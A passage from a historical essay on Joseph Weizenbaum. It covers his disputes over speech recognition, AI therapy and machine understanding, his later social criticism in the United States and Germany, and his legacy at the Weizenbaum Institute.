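They also quarrelled over speech recognition. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of baselessly claiming that the Defense Department paid for the research in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum said he had written no such thing. His book said the sponsor saw the project as a step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and the prediction that governments would use it for snooping was his own opinion. He cited a New York Times report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually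 all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet follow speech.

He was right about what he had written, and his prediction has also held up. *The Computers Are Listening* (Froomkin, The Intercept, 2015) reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA was turning recorded speech into searchable text.

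Lederberg (1976), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had helped to create Dendral, wrote that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He was therefore less confident than Weizenbaum about which inventions were dangerous. He also doubted that treating people as machines leads to atrocity, because the worst tyrannies, including the Nazis, had firmly believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more of it.

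Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* was friendlier. He thought even readers who learned nothing from the book's account of computers could use its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments. McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his review, so the published reply to him still stood.

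### Whether a cure is enough

Colby's proposal can now be tested. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, and the other 104 to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Participants used Therabot for an average of more than six hours and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

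A waiting list is the right comparison for the patients Colby was writing about, who had no therapist, but a weak one for judging whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, much as Colby had proposed, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that people use alone.

In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that he could not see how such a system could cure anybody "in any reasonable sense of the word". The trial makes this hard to maintain unless "cure" means much more than recovering from the symptoms. His main objection still stands, because it concerned how machine therapy would affect people's idea of themselves and, eventually, human culture, which a symptom questionnaire does not measure. But the comparison with lobotomy only weakly supports his case, since a surgeon's damage can be observed in the patient, whereas Weizenbaum only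 predicted the damage from a computer.

Some evidence for the prediction comes from Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies how people relate to machines. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that we start to judge human contact by what a chatbot can deliver. In an October 2026 interview in WIRED's *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, she described humanlike chatbots becoming "dangerously enmeshed" with people during the research for her latest book. Her observations come from interviews without a comparison group, and they do not isolate the effect of therapy. A better test would follow patients of human and machine therapists for several years and ask how they had come to see themselves and other people. For now, McCarthy has the stronger case about the individual patient, while the question about the culture remains open.

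### Whether a machine can understand a person

Weizenbaum's technical forecasts were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. In 1972 he thought that doctors and chemists might be conversing with computers in natural language by the end of the decade, which was far too early. He then expected speech recognition to be too expensive for a hospital, but phones now include it for free. In late 2026 language models hold long conversations on almost any subject and write working programs, so any doubt about whether a machine could hold a sensible conversation is out of date.

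He also claimed that a machine could not understand certain things because it had not lived a human life. This was a change from 1967, when he had argued that understanding only ever needs to be good enough for the purpose. Lederberg dismissed much of the book as a statement of faith but found this part persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of being human and having "shared love".

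Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in May 2026 described hours of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, Claude's answer mentioned the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. Dawkins then gave Claude the text of a novel he was writing, and found its response so subtle and sensitive that he declared Claude conscious.

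Gleick points out that Nagel's paper was no doubt in the training data. That explains the allusion, but not apt comments on an unfinished novel. Such comments would be good evidence of understanding in the 1967 sense, though not of an inner life. Dawkins did not reveal what the chatbot had written, so nobody else can judge how apt its comments were.

Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University defends the stronger position in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026). She argues that the differences that matter between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique since ELIZA. When two people talk, they work out together what they mean, using whatever turns up in the world around them. A computer can use only what somebody has converted into digital input, and Suchman holds that the human capacity for making sense together is lost in this conversion. She wants to demystify computer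 systems and admit their limits without belittling what they can do.

Her title is too strong, given what current chatbots can do. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, described the designer's task as giving a machine grounds for behaving in ways that people find reasonable and responsive to their actions. In typed conversation, language models now behave this way most of the time, and they can ask what a user meant or correct a misunderstanding. If "chat" requires more than that, such as sharing a world with the other person, she may be right, but no improvement in a chatbot's conversation could count against her. The argument would then be about what we value in talking to each other. Weizenbaum's objection to the machine therapist needs only this weaker version of her claim, because it never depended on the machine talking badly.

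### Who answers for the result

Lederberg accepted that people would come to rely on programs nobody had written out in detail. He expected programs to grow in complexity from a human starting point, and thought some hard problems could be solved in no other way. His safeguard was to treat each program as an experiment and trust it only as far as experience justified. Developers now make language models in a similar way, by training them on examples instead of writing their rules, and then testing what they do.

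Testing can establish how often a system is right, but it doesn't tell a person why the system decided against him, which was Weizenbaum's concern. The British Post Office scandal, which involved ordinary accounting software, came close to what he had described. From 1999 onwards, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because a system called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. The law presumed that computers worked properly, so the accused had to challenge records from a system they could not inspect. In 2019 a judge found that faults in Horizon could have produced the shortfalls.

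The Post Office case supports Weizenbaum on how hard it is to argue with "what the machine says". But it counts against his claim that responsibility evaporates, because a public inquiry reported in 2025 that senior Post Office staff had known, or should have known, that the system could make mistakes. Similarly, in 1972 Weizenbaum could cite a programming error that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once because somebody had traced the cause. Suchman, too, wants attention on the people and the economic interests responsible for what computer systems do. Such people existed all along in the Post Office case, but it took twenty years and a lawsuit to establish that the software could have been at fault.

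## Public critic in the United States and Germany, 1976–2008

After *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued less with his AI colleagues and more about the society that paid for their work. At a conference near Vienna in 1979, he joined a working group on ethics led by Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a computer scientist at Humboldt University in East Berlin. In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) records the minimum rule Weizenbaum proposed there: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." This rule is weaker than the position in his book, which also ruled out computers for some things that people may properly do, such as psychotherapy. But it suited his new subjects, mostly weapons and the institutions that bought computers.

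### The computer as a conservative force

In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper The Tech, Diana ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum whether computers were remaking American society or reinforcing old power structures. He answered that the computer had always been "a fundamentally conservative force". He meant that it let institutions avoid changes they might otherwise have had to make.

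His example was the cheque-processing system he had worked on himself. By Spicer's figures, if every Bank of America account needed posting once a day, each month's new accounts added about 94 hours of daily work, enough for twelve more full-time bookkeepers. Weizenbaum thought that without computers the banks might have had to decentralize or reorganize by region, which he called a "social invention". The computer arrived "just in time" to make that unnecessary, and power stayed where it was or became more concentrated. Longreads' *A Certain Danger Lurks There* (2023) calls this perhaps his most fundamental heresy, the belief that the computer revolution was a counter-revolution.

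The argument depends on events that never happened. Weizenbaum offered no evidence that anyone at the bank was thinking of reorganizing it, and the managers could instead have hired the extra bookkeepers or charged more for cheques. Still, historians could test the idea by looking at what an institution's managers were planning before it got computers.

He told ben-Aaron that he had had no such concerns at General Electric, where the work was "a whale of a lot of fun". They came after about ten years at MIT, and by 1985 he was already attributing them to the politics of that earlier time. He did not mention ELIZA here, although ben-Aaron wrote in the introduction that people's reaction to the program moved him to write his book.

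### Schools and weapons

When ben-Aaron asked what role computers should have in education, Weizenbaum wondered why nobody asked the same about bicycles. He thought people were starting with the machine and looking for a problem it could solve, when they should first decide what schools were for. He put command of one's language first, then history and literature, then arithmetic and science. He thought schools were failing "miserably" at teaching language, and cited a report in The Tech that some 800 of about 1,000 MIT freshmen had failed a writing test.

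Weizenbaum argued that even if computers improved reading scores, people would still have to ask why Johnny couldn't read. If he came to school hungry, they should ask what had happened to the free breakfasts, and then why a rich country had so much poverty and gave the military priority over education. In his view, filling schools with computers let people feel they were helping without facing these questions. That is a fair criticism of politicians, but it is less convincing from Johnny's point of view, because he would be better off if a computer taught him to read, even if he was still poor. Weizenbaum supported research on computer-aided teaching but objected to using "entire generations of schoolchildren as experimental subjects".

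He was harsher about weapons. He pointed out that the Americans had built their first computer to calculate the paths of shells, that the British had built theirs to break codes, and that in Germany Konrad Zuse had been working on military aircraft design. He disliked hearing that computer scientists worked "in defense", and wanted people to say that the computer was involved with killing.

He also answered the excuses he heard from colleagues. If "someone else will do it" were a good reason, he said, it would justify murder. Others argued that tools are neutral, since a helicopter can rescue climbers or carry guns. Weizenbaum agreed about the helicopter but thought the argument applied only in "an abstract ideal society". In the United States, the military paid for most computer research, so anyone working on computer vision could predict who would use it first. This reply depends on who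 funds the research, and it is somewhat weaker now that computing has an enormous civilian market.

He had least patience with promises that military research would yield useful by-products. A member of his laboratory had suggested in print that the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme, might give people televisions that changed channel on a spoken command. Weizenbaum believed that most doctors would refuse to work on germ warfare for the sake of the antitoxins it might yield, and would ask to work on the antitoxins directly. He told ben-Aaron that his greatest fear was that the students around him would never be allowed to reach his age.

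### The debate with Klaus Haefner

In 1987 the West German magazine Der Spiegel brought Weizenbaum together with Klaus Haefner, a computer scientist in Bremen who was far more hopeful about computers in daily life. An amateur translated the conversation into English as *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, so the exact wording is uncertain. The interviewers were amused at the start that Weizenbaum was writing his new book against computerization on a word processor, while Haefner dictated to a secretary.

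Haefner regarded computers as the latest stage of a process much older than humanity. Genes had carried the first biological information, nerve cells had later allowed animals to learn, and people were now moving their knowledge into machines. The only limit he saw was that people could transfer only experiences they were conscious of and could put into words. He accepted that something would be left over, but thought it "practically meaningless" for everyday life.

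Weizenbaum thought it was the most important part. He described a woman on the subway who comforts her small child after a fall with a movement of her hand, and so teaches the child what it means to love. "How would you teach that to a computer?" he asked. Haefner replied that her behaviour belonged to the culture in which the child was growing up. He added that he and a presenter at Radio Bremen had read listeners a mixture of human and computer-generated poems, and nobody could tell them apart. Weizenbaum accepted the result but said it proved only that the audience could not hear the difference. He argued that a poet is trying to express an experience, which a computer does not have.

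They also disagreed about whether a computer produces information. Weizenbaum compared the computer to a power station, which only converts energy from one form to another. If a program works through a huge equation and prints 17, he argued, the number means nothing until somebody relates it to the problem. Haefner answered that the user would not have run the program if he had already known the answer. These positions are compatible, since the 17 is new to the user and is informative because he knows what he asked.

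Weizenbaum and Haefner's most useful disagreement was about medical diagnosis by computer. Weizenbaum imagined a country doctor outside Boston who buys a diagnostic program because he feels he owes his patients every available help. The program would also let him see more patients in less time. A year or two later, the doctor finds that he has become the program's servant and no longer takes much interest in his patients. Haefner thought such a program might do the routine examinations and leave the doctor more time for each patient as a person. Neither man had evidence. Their predictions differ on how the doctor would spend the time he saves, which depends on how medicine is organized as well as on the program.

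Haefner was enthusiastic about computers but shared Weizenbaum's view of military computing. He said the simplest remedy for an empty consumer culture would be an agreement to slow computerization, like the SALT treaties on nuclear arms, but he didn't believe voters would support one. Weizenbaum admitted at the end that his computer was away for an upgrade and that he "really missed it".

### A German audience

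Weizenbaum retired from MIT in 1988 and moved to Berlin in 1996, but he had an audience in Germany long before then. He first lectured at Hamburg University in November 1971, according to *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (Oberquelle, 2003), a record of the ceremony at which the university gave him an honorary doctorate. *Weizenbaum's Worlds* (2023), a workshop programme from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, reports that the Technical University of Berlin invited him for the 1979/80 academic year and that he stayed in West Germany for two years.

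At the Hamburg ceremony the computer scientist Christiane Floyd, a friend since 1972, explained why Germans listened to Weizenbaum. German students, trade unionists and peace activists were already worried about the use of computers in the workplace, in weapons and in the collection of personal data. They also disliked the idea that people were machines. But they had trouble turning these worries into clear arguments, and nobody encouraged them to try. Weizenbaum's book gave them the arguments, and he came to their meetings. Floyd said the book had cut him off from his old colleagues and he had become the prophet of another community.

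Thomas Barthel, who also spoke at the ceremony, was typical of the people Weizenbaum won over. As a young programmer he had blamed himself for never finding every error in a large program. In 1971 he heard Weizenbaum say that nobody could. About eight years later Barthel helped organize a conference where typesetters who had lost their trade to computers spoke. The president of the German computer science society let the organizers know that he did not want the profession to pursue the matter. With Weizenbaum's help, Barthel set up FORBIT, a centre that did research for people affected by computers.

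The obituary in FIfF-Kommunikation, a German computer scientists' magazine, quotes a simpler explanation for the move to Berlin from The New York Times: his childhood and the language drew Weizenbaum back, and younger Germans liked his social criticism. He was also good in front of an audience. Brunnstein remembered a panel in Munich in the late 1980s at which Minsky said he dreamed of connecting his brain to large databases. Weizenbaum wished him a long life and said his own dream was that, the day after Minsky's death, people would find a letter in Minsky's desk saying he hadn't meant it.

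It is harder to show that he changed what researchers did. Bernd Neumann, an AI researcher at Hamburg, recalled that Weizenbaum's criticism made his colleagues ask whether their work was defensible, but he could not remember anyone leaving the field because of it. Students on his pattern recognition course asked whether the research should continue, since cruise missiles used the technique to match the ground below with a stored map. They concluded that it had enough beneficial uses to go on, which was the defence Weizenbaum had rejected in The Tech.

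### The German books

In *Kurs auf den Eisberg* (*Course for the Iceberg*, 1984), Weizenbaum tried to rouse readers, whereas his 1976 book had been mainly analytical. He drew on the campaign that he, David Parnas and other American computer scientists were waging against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. They argued that nobody could control such complex military software. Brunnstein notes that Weizenbaum sometimes calls on people to refuse computerization that they recognize as risky. Weizenbaum also argues that the individual's supposed powerlessness is a dangerous illusion, because people who believe they are powerless become so.

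Accounts differ on whether Weizenbaum was a pessimist. The historian W. Patrick McCray presented his 2023 workshop talk as an account of Weizenbaum's "Politics of Pessimism", while Wilfried Brauer, who gave the main speech at the Hamburg ceremony, called him a sceptical optimist. The iceberg in his book's title supports McCray's description, but Weizenbaum also told readers that they had more power than they thought, which a thorough pessimist would have had no reason to do.

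*Computermacht und Gesellschaft* (*Computer Power and Society*, 2001) collects talks in which Weizenbaum extended his criticism to education and to the poor quality of information on the internet. In one of them he returned to his quarrel with Haefner and asked where meaning comes from, using a thought experiment from the virologist Hans-Alfred Rosenthal. A biologist who knows nothing about birds receives the complete DNA of a chicken and works out every gene and protein. Rosenthal held that the biologist still could not picture the chicken or its life. Weizenbaum thought the computer scientist was in the same position, because a computer handles signals, which acquire meaning only when somebody interprets them. According to Fuchs-Kittowski, he was willing to suppose that a computer given many good poems could produce another beautiful one, but he saw a difference in that a poet wants to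 tell us something. His view of poetry is therefore compatible with the existence of programs that write good verse, though no poem could count as evidence against it.

In 2006 Weizenbaum published *Wo sind sie, die Inseln der Vernunft im Cyberstrom?*, a book of conversations with the journalist Gunna Wendt that appeared in English in 2015 as *Islands in the Cyberstream*. The conversations cover natural science as a religion, computers in schools and, once more, the illusion of powerlessness. Brunnstein describes the book as a humanist reply to optimism about the information society and a warning about the risks of continuing to build systems that nobody can control.

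### Last warnings and death

Fuchs-Kittowski recalls that Weizenbaum, in one of his final talks, repeated that computers have no feelings and added that Minsky had admitted failing to give robots any. *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 booklet from the Weizenbaum Institute, reports that he was also convinced that technology alone could not save people from climate change, and that they would need a "resistance to greed" in how they live and do business.

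He died on 5 March 2008 at Gröben, south of Berlin, and is buried in the Jewish cemetery at Weißensee. Brunnstein's memorial speech gives 5 February, but the FIfF obituary and the institute both give March.

### Was he hostile to technology?

When Fuchs-Kittowski invited him to Humboldt University in 1979, Weizenbaum said the visit would be a satisfaction, because as a Jewish boy he had always had to sneak past the building. The seminar there took place a week after the Soviet war in Afghanistan began. He told the university's vice-chancellor that he was no particular friend of East Germany and had come as an American patriot, because the arms race was ruining his country's economy.

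The Technical University in West Berlin then did not award Weizenbaum an honorary doctorate it had planned, and Humboldt rejected one that Fuchs-Kittowski proposed. There is little evidence for the claim that German academics considered Weizenbaum an enemy of technology. Fuchs-Kittowski attributes this view to "at least one committee member" at Humboldt, whom he does not name, and gives no reason for the Technical University's decision. He places that decision after the seminar, so the visit to East Berlin may have counted against Weizenbaum, but he does not say so.

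Other universities were more willing. Adelphi University in New York gave Weizenbaum an honorary doctorate in 1984, and Bremen did so in 1998. In 2001 he received the Grand Cross of Germany's Order of Merit. At the ceremony in Hamburg in January 2003, Brauer said that Weizenbaum did not oppose computer science, or even AI if it was "decent". Neumann also thanked him on behalf of Hamburg's AI researchers, even though he had criticized them.

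Fuchs-Kittowski reports that Weizenbaum often told friends, "I'm not an AI critic, I'm a critic of society." This is a friend's recollection from long afterwards, but it agrees with the 1985 interview, where Weizenbaum blamed hungry schoolchildren and computerized weapons on American priorities. However, he also criticized AI itself. He had called computer psychotherapy immoral without asking what kind of society would use it, and he told Haefner that nobody could put human experience into a computer.

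His part in founding Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group that campaigned against the computerization of war, is also uncertain. Fuchs-Kittowski, Oberquelle's volume and the institute's booklet all call him a co-founder, but none explains what he did. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* traces the group to an online discussion that computer scientists at Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory began in October 1981. They created CPSR the next year. Weizenbaum worked on the other side of the country, so it is safer to call him a prominent early supporter unless the group's own papers show more. He did receive its Norbert Wiener Award, in 1988 according to the institute or 1998 according to the Hamburg volume.

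There is much better evidence of Weizenbaum's involvement in FIfF, the German counterpart, founded in 1984. Barthel remembered Weizenbaum phoning to insist that he come to Bonn for the founding, and the obituary says that Weizenbaum brought Pentagon strategy papers that were hard to obtain in Germany. He sat on FIfF's board until he died.

### The Weizenbaum Institute and the 2026 anniversaries

In 2014 the German government decided to set up a national institute to study the internet and its effects on society. It opened in Berlin in 2017 as the Weizenbaum Institute. The institute's *About Joseph Weizenbaum* says the founders wanted his informed criticism of "unreflective faith in technology" as a model for their work. It also says he was instrumental in developing the internet. That description is generous, since the Hamburg volume mentions only early work on parts of the Arpanet.

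The Weizenbaum Institute marked 2026 as sixty years of ELIZA and fifty years of computer criticism. Its *Events* page lists a discussion of *Inventing ELIZA* in September and a lecture by McCray on 10 November, "Power, Corruption, and Lies – Joe Weizenbaum and the Myth of 'Thinking Machines'". McCray was to give the same talk in Basel the next day. The talk's abstract, in eikones' *Media Studies and AI Literacies* (2026), places the 1976 book in a period when many people were pessimistic about large technological systems and felt unable to escape their power. In that context, Weizenbaum looks less like a solitary rebel. Zachary Loeb had argued something similar at the 2023 workshop, drawing on Weizenbaum's letters to the critic Lewis Mumford, who had been warning about computers since before ELIZA.

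The institute's booklet applies the bank argument to current AI. Its examples are mostly of bias, such as image generators that show women in traditional roles and banks that lend less to women than to equally qualified men. Weizenbaum described a different problem, in which a machine relieves the pressure that might have forced an institution to change. The booklet has a closer parallel in its discussion of therapy apps, whose supporters argue that an app is better than no help when waiting lists are long. Weizenbaum would have asked whether the apps made it easier for governments to leave the waiting lists as they were.
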